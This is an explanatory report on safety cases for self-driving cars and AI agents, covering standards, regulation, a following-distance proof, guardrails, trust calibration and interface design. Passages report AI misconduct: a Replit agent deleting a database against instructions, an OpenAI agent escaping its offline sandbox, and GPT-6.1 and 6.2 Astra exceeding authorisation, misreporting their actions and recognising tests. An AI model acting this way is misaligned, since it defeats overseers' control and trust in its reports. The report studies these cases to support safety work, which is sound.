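Four industry standards help developers of automated vehicles decide what a safety case should cover. All four could apply to a car that fails to brake for a stopped van.

| Standard | What it adds | Example with the van |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. It grades hazards by severity, exposure and how well people can control them, and requires more rigorous work for the higher grades. | The camera stops working. |
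| ISO 21448 (2022) | Covers hazards without any fault, caused by the limits of a design or by foreseeable misuse. Developers search for unknown dangerous scenarios and reduce the known ones. | The camera works, but the network doesn't recognise the van in low sun. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Applies these ideas to AI components, including their training data, evaluation and monitoring. | The training data contained too few vans in low sun. |
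| UL 4600 (first edition, 2020) | Sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address, and requires independent assessment and safety indicators after release. | The safety case has no evidence about low sun, and nobody is tracking late braking. |

None of the four standards sets a maximum crash rate for a learned driving system. ISO 26262 has numerical targets for random hardware failures, but these don't cover errors such as a network misidentifying a van. ISO 21448 requires developers to justify their own acceptance criteria, so a company can follow all four standards and still have to defend its choice of maximum crash rate, the number that matters most to the public.

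### The law in late 2026

The first global rules for driverless systems have passed their main vote but are not yet in force. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the same requirements under two international agreements. The version under the 1958 agreement is a regulation provisionally numbered 185. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July. If they don't, it takes effect around the end of January 2027.

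AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approved vehicles without further checks, and that the rules don't cover driver assistance. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each of those countries decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of that version.

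New global rules for driverless vehicles will require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, credible test methods and a recorder for safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after release. The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group says in session reports published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also treats the safety case as central.

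A self-driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers compare their system with a model of a reference driver, a list of expected behaviours, or both, without favouring any one method. In comments on a draft regulation published in Collision Repair Mag, William Wallace of Consumer Reports objects that such a comparison needs clear, objective and measurable criteria. His concern is reasonable, since two companies could meet the same standard with evidence that nobody can compare. A fixed limit on the crash rate would be clearer, but a new fleet couldn't prove that it met one.

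Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves, and the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains a draft. The draft standard is that of "careful and competent" human drivers, which the department considers higher than the average because the average includes drunk and distracted people. The department has rejected a numerical target for now because it expects early fleets to be too small for statistically significant results, and because crash figures would arrive too late for the decision to authorise a vehicle.

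The draft instead lists ten principles that describe behaviour. One says that vehicles should behave predictably, which includes acting in ways that other road users understand. A stochastic planner could be predictable in this sense to someone on the pavement. The department left explainability to other parts of the rules. Another principle requires vehicles to obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, so driving into a closed lane would count against a car even if it hit nobody. Parliament still has to approve the final version, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* by techUK, a technology trade body that supports the draft.

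Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold. It also doesn't require identical outputs, so it doesn't forbid random sampling. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

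Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, which fall under the EU's vehicle approval laws. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. The article does cover a language agent that screens job applicants, but generally not one that books meeting rooms.

### A following distance with a proof

Some dangers on the road are simple enough for a written rule. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed a set of rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. One of them calculates how far a car must stay behind the car in front:

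$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rule gives the distance needed in the worst case within stated limits, where the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds, then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

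Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the two braking rates are 4 and 8 metres per second squared.

1. During the response time, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres to stop.
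4. The required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

As long as the assumptions hold, the rear car can't hit the front car if it keeps this distance and brakes as the rule requires when the gap becomes too small. The proof works for any planner, so a learned planner can generate any path, and a short program rejects the ones that break the rule.

The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car can always brake at 6 instead of 4, it needs only 22 metres. If it takes a full second to respond, it needs about 57. With optimistic values, the car keeps up with traffic, but its safety proof fails on a wet road. Cautious values leave a gap that other drivers will keep moving into. The rule then requires the car to restore a safe distance, but a crash could happen first. The name includes "responsibility" because the rules aim only to ensure that the car doesn't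 cause a crash.

The proof also fails if the car doesn't detect what is in front of it. Suppose the rear car is 40.4 metres behind when the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and its perception system misses the front car for the first 1.5 seconds. The rear car travels 30 metres in that time and another 10 while it responds, which leaves about 25 metres before it reaches the stopped car. Braking at 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 50 km/h. The checking program doesn't detect a violation during those 1.5 seconds, because the front car isn't in its data. The Cruise robotaxi that hit a bus had a similar problem, since its software had the wrong position for the rear of the bus.

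The Mobileye researchers propose handling perception errors by combining systems that fail independently, such as one based on cameras and another on radar and laser sensors. This should help, but heavy rain can affect both systems. A safety case that uses a proof like this one therefore needs statistical evidence about perception, including how often the systems fail together.

### Limits around a language agent

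Developers can put similar limits around language agents, the simplest being a fixed output format. Before the model picks each token, a program sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others. This guarantees that a refund request has an account number and an amount, but the account may still be wrong.

A format that is too narrow can also force a bad answer. Suppose an agent may only reply "approve" or "refuse". The model gives these words probabilities of 2% and 1%, and most of the remaining 97% goes to words that would begin a question to the customer. When the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, "approve" gets 67%. The log then records a decision where the model would probably have asked for more information, so the format should include options to ask a question and to pass the case to a person.

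Limits on actions are more effective when a separate program enforces them. The Replit assistant deleted a database despite instructions not to, but it couldn't have done so with a read-only account. For a refund agent, the program can allow one refund per order, send money only to the original payment card, and cap refunds at $1,000 a day. The agent then can't lose more than that in a day through this program, whatever it does.

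Such a guarantee depends on the barrier working. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot through a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses, although the agent was supposed to work offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Testers should therefore try to break through the barrier and measure how long it takes to stop the agent after an alert.

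Human review can make a less reliable agent usable. The Princeton researchers point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant when a person approves its work, yet unacceptable when it acts alone. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the error rate falls from 10% to 2%. The reviewer should check the changes to the database, because the agent's own summary may leave out the mistake. When nobody reviews actions beforehand, the researchers consider the ability to undo them especially important. An operator can restore a deleted record but usually can't recall an email.

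Voting over several runs is another option. If each run is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three runs are right is

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

If an agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent between runs, taking the majority answer from three runs cuts the error rate from 10% to about 3%. But if the agent fails the same 10% of tasks on every run, all three runs agree on the wrong answer and accuracy stays at 90%. If half of the errors are shared, voting raises accuracy to about 94%. Voting lowers accuracy on tasks where the agent is usually wrong. For example, three independent runs that are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only about 35% of the time.

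For actions that are hard to undo, the operator can require all three runs to agree and send every other case to a person. If each run is 90% accurate and errors are independent, the system would act correctly on 73% of tasks, act wrongly on at most 0.1%, and send the other 27% to a person. If the runs always make the same errors, it would still act wrongly on 10% of tasks and send none to a person. The repeated-run tests described earlier show which situation is closer to the truth. The runs must also only propose an action, because a customer could get three refunds if each run issued one.

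### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of how the model behaved in tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose its actions.

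The model had improved in another way, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. But it could carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The two changes may be related, since an agent that works round obstacles may treat a missing permission as another one. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause. A test that measured only completed tasks would have made the new version look better than the old one.

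On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a new process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. The company now also uses safety cases, and says it relies on several layers of protection because any one may fail.

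The new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to the safety document OpenAI published with it, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This resembles one of the problems that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions, and describes a new central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

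GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. According to the commentary, test results become more misleading as this happens, so similar scores may mean that safety has declined. The scores alone can't show whether it has, but they are weaker evidence of safety for the new model than for the old one. OpenAI's decision in September shows that it will hold back a model that falls short. Without published failure rates and a threshold set in advance, outsiders can't judge whether it applied the same standard in November.

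### A release checklist

1. Define where and how people will use the system, including roads, weather, tasks and tools, and decide what it does outside those conditions.
2. List the serious harms and set a maximum acceptable rate for each before looking at the test results. Include harm to particular groups, such as pedestrians.
3. Record the exact version of the software, model, prompts, rules and hardware, and test that version.
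4. Repeat each test, using several cars or many different tasks.
5. Report the upper limit on each failure rate, and don't count near-identical tests as independent evidence.
6. Compare the simulator with physical tests in scenarios where the car often fails.
7. Test the limits around the system with missing objects, wrong data and deliberate attempts to get past them.
8. Practise stopping the system and undoing its actions, and measure how long this takes.
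9. Compare the new version with the old one test by test, and investigate every new failure even if the total has improved.
10. Give the safety case to someone who has no stake in the launch and has the authority to refuse it.
11. Release to a small share of cars or users first, with written conditions for stopping.

### What to test again after an update

Carmakers don't generally have to repeat every test after a software update. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer needs an approved process for deciding whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, the authorities have to assess the change. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires them to repeat a full set of driver-assistance tests after each update. The details for driverless systems are still being developed, and a list of topics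 from the UN drafting group, published by GlobalAutoRegs in spring 2026, included "system updates and thresholds".

A developer who wants to know whether the system is still safe has to consider which evidence the update has made obsolete.

| Change | Test again | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained driving network | The full set of scenarios, and physical tests of the most dangerous ones | Tests of the brakes and of separate rule-based limits |
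| New camera or camera position | Perception in all light and weather conditions, on several cars | Tests of the planner with correct object lists |
| Changed rule or limit | Every scenario in which the rule acts, especially near its threshold | Tests of perception |
| New city or road type | Local signs, road layouts, weather and traffic | Tests of braking and steering under similar conditions |
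| New language model | All repeated-run tests, including permissions and honest reporting | Tests showing that a separate program blocks forbidden actions |
| New prompt or tool for an agent | Tasks that use it, and a sample of all the others | Tests of limits that the new tool can't bypass |

A retrained network needs the widest testing, since retraining can change its response to any scene. The Princeton researchers recommend retesting language agents regularly, because providers often update their models. An operator that buys a model from another company should stay on one version where possible and run a small set of repeated tests every day to detect unannounced changes.

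Miles driven by the old version still provide some evidence about the new one. If a developer replays 100,000 recorded scenes and the new version chooses a clearly different action in 200 of them, engineers can review those 200. The unchanged decisions are a reason to expect similar performance in similar scenes, but the developer can't count the old miles as miles driven by the new version.

A gradual release provides some direct evidence and limits the damage from a shared fault. If a company installs an update on 40 of its 4,000 cars, and each drives 1,000 miles a week, they cover 40,000 miles in the first week. By the rule of three, a week without a serious failure only rules out rates above about one in 13,000 miles. That is enough to find a common fault while the other 3,960 cars still have the old software. For rarer faults, the company has to rely on its scenario tests and on being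 able to restore the old version quickly.

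## Keeping users' trust in line with reliability

A company can't fully control how people use its software. The driver of a self-driving car decides when it is safe to glance at a phone, and a clerk supervising an AI agent that handles refunds decides which refunds to read before approving them. Both decisions depend partly on how much the person trusts the system, which may be too much or too little.

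### What calibrated trust means

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Calibrated trust* matches what the system can do. *Overtrust* exceeds it and leads people to rely on the system when they shouldn't. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of what the system can do. They cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In *The more you know* (2019), Kraus applies this idea to cars, where a driver who undertrusts the automation keeps control even when the car would drive more safely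 by itself.

Trust can match a system's average performance and still be wrong on every task. Suppose an agent gets 99% of address changes right but only 71% of refunds, and handles equal numbers of each. A clerk who expects it to be right 85% of the time is correct on average, but trusts it too little on address changes and too much on refunds. Lee and See say such trust has poor *resolution*, because it hardly changes when the system's capability changes. Trust should also follow changes in capability over time. A driver who trusts a car on a clear morning should trust it less when the sun is low, if its cameras work less well then.

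### Does trust begin with predictability?

Researchers often treat predictability as the foundation of trust. The idea came from psychologists who studied close relationships and described trust as growing in stages. People first learn to predict what a partner will do, then come to see the partner as dependable, and finally have faith in the partner even in new situations. Muir and Moray applied these stages to machines in 1996. A new operator must judge a machine mostly by what it has done so far, which helps only if the machine behaves consistently. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 5% too little by setting it 5% higher, but no setting will correct a pump that is sometimes 5% low and sometimes 5% high.

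Muir and Moray tested the idea with operators of a simulated pasteurising plant. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* explains that they expected trust to grow from predictability to dependability to faith, but their results suggested that operators started with faith and learned to judge predictability later. Someone who has just bought a car might plausibly do the same if its software has an impressive name. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with students in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, dependability predicted overall trust best, not faith. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, also describe a failure to replicate the original order and call for more attempts.

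The order is therefore unsettled, and a developer shouldn't assume that a consistent system will earn trust before an inconsistent one. Predictability also doesn't justify trust by itself. The rented Tesla headed for the cones on all ten runs, so it was highly predictable, but its driver was right not to trust it there.

### Asking people and watching them

The simplest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. It might ask users to rate the system from 0 to 100, or to agree or disagree with statements such as "I can count on this system". The answers are easy to collect and compare, but they depend on what each person means by trust.

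A tester can also record how often people accept, check or override the system's output. These counts mean little unless the tester separates the cases where the system was right from those where it was wrong. Suppose a clerk reviews 200 proposals from an agent, 180 right and 20 wrong.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without a check | 144 | 14 |
| Checked | 36 | 6 |

The clerk checks 21% of the proposals but catches only 6 of the 20 errors. Checking 21% at random would catch about four, so the clerk's trust has almost no resolution. The overall acceptance rate of 79% would not show this.

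Testers can measure trust with bets, a method that falls between asking participants how much they trust a system and watching how they use it. If a participant would rather bet $2 on the system's next attempt than on a coin toss, they must think it will succeed at least half the time. By changing the odds, the tester can find the success rate the participant expects without having to define trust.

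People's answers to questionnaires about trust often don't match their behaviour, because trust is only one influence on what they do. Lee and See point out that operators may trust an automated system but not use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People who doubt a system may still use it because they are overworked or doubt themselves even more. In a 1993 experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected more of an automated system's failures (53%) than those who scored low (19%). A company that used such a scale to choose attentive supervisors could have picked the wrong people.

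### After people see an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon a good forecasting program once they have seen its mistakes, using five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In three studies, participants predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

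In four of the studies, the researchers divided participants into groups that saw the model's past results, a person's, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or that person's. The person was usually the participant themselves, but in one study it was a stranger.

The model did better than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task and nearly twice as large on the airline task. Yet in all four studies, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and 610 of them saw the model outperform the person. Even participants who had seen the model do better chose it less often than those who had not seen it perform, although in one of the four studies this difference could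 have been due to chance.

Confidence scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, help explain why. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing the model perform reduced confidence in it in all four studies, whereas seeing a person's larger mistakes clearly reduced confidence in the person in only one. The scores don't explain everything, because people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in both forecasters but still mostly bet on the person, a preference that a questionnaire alone would have missed.

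Participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model, though they were mistaken to choose a forecaster that was even less accurate. The researchers had told them that thoughtful analysts built the model, but on the student task its predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average. Someone who guessed the 50th percentile for every student would have been off by about 25 points.

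### What qualifies the finding

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than other people. This is compatible with the result from Dietvorst and colleagues, because Logg and colleagues studied people who had not watched the algorithm fail. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that participants who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in the person. The kind of task matters too, as earlier studies reviewed by Logg and colleagues found that people preferred friends' recommendations to a computer's for books, films and jokes.

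Whether people use a model also depends on how much control they have over its output. In the 2015 student studies, participants had to accept either the model's forecasts or the person's for all ten official predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies in which some participants could adjust the forecasts. They found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output even slightly. Allowing small changes can be worthwhile, since a user who can move a forecast by at most five points can add at most five points of error. But a clerk who can change any refund by any amount can undo most of the agent's accuracy.

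Trust can also recover after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people worked with a robot on two construction tasks and rated their trust from 0 to 100. On the delivery task, average trust rose from 65 to 77 after a success, fell to about 57 after a failure, and returned to 66 after the robot apologised with a sad face. On the other task, trust fell from 74 to 54 and recovered to 62. The apology may not fully explain these recoveries. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a robot that helps people bathe fell when it first made errors, then returned almost to its original level while the errors continued. The researchers could not explain why, but suggest that participants may have seen the errors as minor.

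That recovery is not necessarily good news. If trust returns to its old level while the system keeps failing at the same rate, people may have got used to the failures without learning when to expect them. A developer should also check whether trust ended up closer to the system's real reliability.

### When in a task the failure comes

The timing of a system's failures can affect how much people trust it, even when the number of failures is the same. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people operate a robot whose level of autonomy they could change. The robot became less reliable at a different point in each run. These drops affected how much people trusted it, and when and how often they switched modes. People's trust was also more closely linked to their own actions than to the robot's performance, so a skilled operator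 and a clumsy one could trust the same robot differently.

The group returned to the question in 2013 and measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. Early failures reduced trust in a way that the usual questionnaire at the end did not show. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) summarises the group's finding as a simple rule that the earlier an unreliable period comes, the more it damages trust.

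An invented example shows how a final questionnaire can reverse the result. Two operators each start a ten-minute run with trust of 80. One sees a failure after one minute, and their trust drops to 40, then recovers by four points a minute. The other sees the same failure after nine minutes.

| | Trust at the end | Average trust over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Failure after one minute | 76 | 60 |
| Failure after nine minutes | 44 | 76 |

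The operator who saw the early failure distrusted the robot for most of the run, even though the late failure looks worse in the final questionnaire. That operator might have steered by hand during this time and seen little of the robot's later good performance. Similarly, a car owner whose first drive includes sudden braking for no reason may switch the system off for months and never learn how rarely this happens.

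The 2013 study also found that trust was slow to change, and that showing operators the robot's confidence changed how they used the robot but did not necessarily change how much they trusted it. A developer who tests such a display only with a trust questionnaire could therefore wrongly conclude that the display had no effect.

First impressions are powerful because people form them on very little evidence. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants in virtual reality judged how reliable a robot was before they had seen enough attempts to know. Robinette and Wagner (2015) found in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* that trust fell significantly after a robot guide failed once. One failure, or even five successes, is often weak evidence of how reliable a robot is.

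### Why people stop watching a system that works

People have little reason to keep watching a system that seldom fails. Parasuraman and Riley include reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people perform flight-simulator tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. People caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. Consistency makes a system easier to test and plan around, but it can also make the system's supervisor less alert.

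AMCI Testing (2024), a commercial firm that evaluates cars, described the same danger in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system. Its drivers covered more than 1,000 miles of city streets, rural roads, mountain roads and freeways with software versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3. They had to intervene more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* (Dnistran, 2024) describes one case in which the car ran a red light at night although its cameras had detected the lights, and another in which it crossed a double yellow line towards oncoming traffic. AMCI's director, Guy Mangiamele, was most troubled that the car could handle a stretch of road many times and then fail on it.

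He also warned that the system seems infallible in anyone's first five minutes, and the figures support this. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 2.5 miles in five minutes. If interventions happen independently, once every 13 miles on average, about 82% of drivers would not have to intervene in that time. Most new users would therefore start with a flawless drive, even though the system needs help several times in an hour of driving at 60 miles per hour.

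The measured rate of interventions depends on who is counting. AMCI Testing's *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* says that its drivers intervene whenever the car puts its occupants or other people at risk. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions* cites owners' reports from more than 14,000 miles with 12.5.1 versions, which give 31 miles between disengagements of any kind and 174 between critical ones. Allowing for random error, AMCI's figure of 13 miles could be anywhere from about 11 to 17, so chance can't explain the gap. The routes probably differed, and professional testers may intervene earlier than owners. Owners may also have stopped noticing some risks, but neither set of figures can show whether they have.

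Despite AMCI's claim, its results don't prove that drivers become complacent, because the firm counted the car's failures, not lapses in its own drivers' attention. Better evidence comes from a study the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2024, in which 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot drove a Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with the system on and set off 3,858 attention warnings. As the weeks passed, they learned to respond to the first warning, so fewer warnings escalated even though the drivers spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more.

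AMCI tested Tesla's software again in 2026, over more than 1,000 miles in fair weather. CCJ's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (2026) reports dramatically better control of the car but persistent mistakes in choosing routes and lanes. The 2024 rate of one intervention every 13 miles therefore doesn't describe the current software. The drivers' task is still the same, though, and Mangiamele warned that a smoother car lulls them into watching it less closely.

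Whether a more reliable self-driving car is safer depends on how much less attention its driver pays. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 13 miles and its driver misses 5% of them. In 10,000 miles, the car makes about 769 mistakes and the driver misses 38. If an update makes mistakes ten times rarer but the driver now misses 60% of them, the driver misses 46, so driving has become more dangerous. If the driver misses only 20%, the number falls to 15. An update makes driving more dangerous only if the share of mistakes the driver misses grows by a larger factor than the number of mistakes shrinks, so a developer needs to measure both.

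### What people infer from a chatbot's answers

Readers of a chatbot's answer often have no independent way to tell whether it is right, whereas the driver of a car can at least see the road. Most services show only one answer, so readers don't learn that another run might have contradicted it. In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues gave 252 people one or more passages that a language model had written in answer to a question. People who saw inconsistent passages thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. The benefit was larger with two passages than with three, perhaps because comparing three takes more effort.

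This result is good for calibration, because people lowered their opinion of the system for a valid reason and learned more. But side-by-side answers reveal only errors that vary from run to run. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to 6% of questions, and has a 50% chance of giving a particular wrong answer to another 8%. Its average error rate is 10%. A reader who compares two answers to each question and checks every disagreement will still miss errors on 8% of all questions, because both answers are wrong in the same way. Readers who take agreement as proof could be more confident in those errors than if they had seen one answer.

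A phrase such as "I'm not sure" is quicker to read than a second answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with its answers less often, trusted it less and gave more accurate answers themselves. A general phrase, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Developers therefore can't assume that two phrases with the same literal meaning will have the same effect. They also need to attach the phrase to answers that are more likely to be wrong, because random hedging would make users doubt correct answers as often as incorrect ones.

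Even when a model's internal probabilities indicate that an answer may be wrong, readers may not be able to tell from the text. The calibration scores described earlier don't measure what readers believe. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

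People also use one answer to judge what else a model can do. A teacher who sees a student solve a hard calculus problem can reasonably expect the student to manage simple arithmetic, but a language model may solve the calculus problem and fail at the arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) draws on about 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 kinds of task. Participants saw how a system had answered one question and judged whether it would answer another correctly. Their inferences followed patterns that a computer could predict. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

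A more capable model can do worse in practice because people give it more work. Suppose a correct answer saves $1 and a wrong one costs $10. People are wary of a weak model and give it only 20 of their 100 tasks, where it is right 98% of the time. They gain $15.60 on average. They trust a stronger model enough to give it all 100 tasks, but it gets only 85 right, and they lose $65. The stronger model could have done at least as well on the original 20, so the loss comes from people's choice of tasks.

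These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models make fewer mistakes, so the gaps between how accurate users think the models are and how accurate they actually are may have shrunk. The gaps may also have grown on some tasks, because users who see a model solve hard problems fluently have more reason to expect it to succeed everywhere. A company that releases a new model should repeat the experiments with its own users instead of reusing the old figures.

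### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an error costs 100, a check costs 4 and catches every error, and the system is right 95% of the time. A check is worth making whenever the chance of an error is above 4%. The system can also flag the 20% of cases where it is least reliable. It is right in 79% of those cases and 99% of the rest, which averages 95% overall.

| What the user checks | Average cost per task |
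|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| Everything | 4 |
| A random 20% | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8 |
| The flagged 20% | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 |

A user who overestimates the system's accuracy at 99% checks nothing and loses 5 per task. A user who correctly estimates it at 95% but ignores the flag checks everything and loses 4, as does a user who trusts nothing after seeing one error. Correcting a user's estimate of overall accuracy therefore reduces the loss by only 1 per task, while learning which cases to doubt reduces it by another 2.4.

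The saving depends on the flag's discrimination, or how well it picks out errors. This flag scores about 0.84, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the agents on Princeton's dashboard. If the flag still covered 20% of cases but scored 0.75, checking the flagged cases would cost about 2.4. At 0.54, it would cost 4.4, and the user would do better to check everything.

People also miss errors when they check, partly because they get tired of finding nothing. If each check catches only 80% of errors, checking everything costs 5, the same as checking nothing, while checking only the flagged cases costs about 2.4. Checking only flagged cases may also help people concentrate, because they find an error in about one case in five, compared with one in twenty when they check everything.

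### What an interface should show

Users can't tell which answers to check from a single accuracy figure, even a correct one. A refund agent's screen should show its success rate for each kind of request, with the number of cases behind it, and mark individual cases with a high chance of error. A car's display should likewise show when the system is tracking the road poorly, early enough for the driver to act. A warning half a second before a collision, even if accurate, is of little use to a driver who has stopped watching the road.

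The designer has to test the warning on real errors before showing it to users. They will learn to ignore it if it gives many false alarms, but may assume that an unmarked answer is certain to be right if it gives none. For a chatbot, first-person wording seems to work better than an impersonal disclaimer. If the service runs the model twice, the designer can show users where the answers differ, but should tell them that agreement doesn't prove the answers correct.

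Making checks easier can help as much as improving the flag. If a screen shows the refund, the original payment and the relevant rule side by side, a check might cost 1 instead of 4. In the earlier example, checking everything would then cost 1 per task, the same as checking only the flagged cases.

Users also need to know when their experience is out of date. After a software update, a car may behave differently at a junction its driver has used safely for a year. The car should display a list of the functions that have changed and prompt the driver to supervise them closely, instead of showing a general notice about improvements. Users need a similar warning when a new language model is released under the same product name.

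The operator can keep measuring trust by recording which proposals people accept, which they check, and which turn out to be right. For work that doesn't endanger anyone, it can also add a few proposals with known errors to keep reviewers in practice and measure how many they catch. It should also have someone check a small random share of the unflagged cases, because an update could make the flag less reliable without anyone noticing. In the example, checking 5% of these cases would raise the average cost from 1.6 to about 1.7.

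## Judging and explaining failures in public

Users can weigh a system's failure against all the times it worked for them, but most people have never ridden in the car or used the chatbot that failed, and know about the failure only from the news. News reports are a poor sample because they leave out the times when nothing went wrong. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, point out that about 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018, and that one death in Arizona, which involved a self-driving Uber test car, got far more attention than any of the others. But the people who read such reports also sit on juries, vote, and decide whether to ride in a robotaxi.

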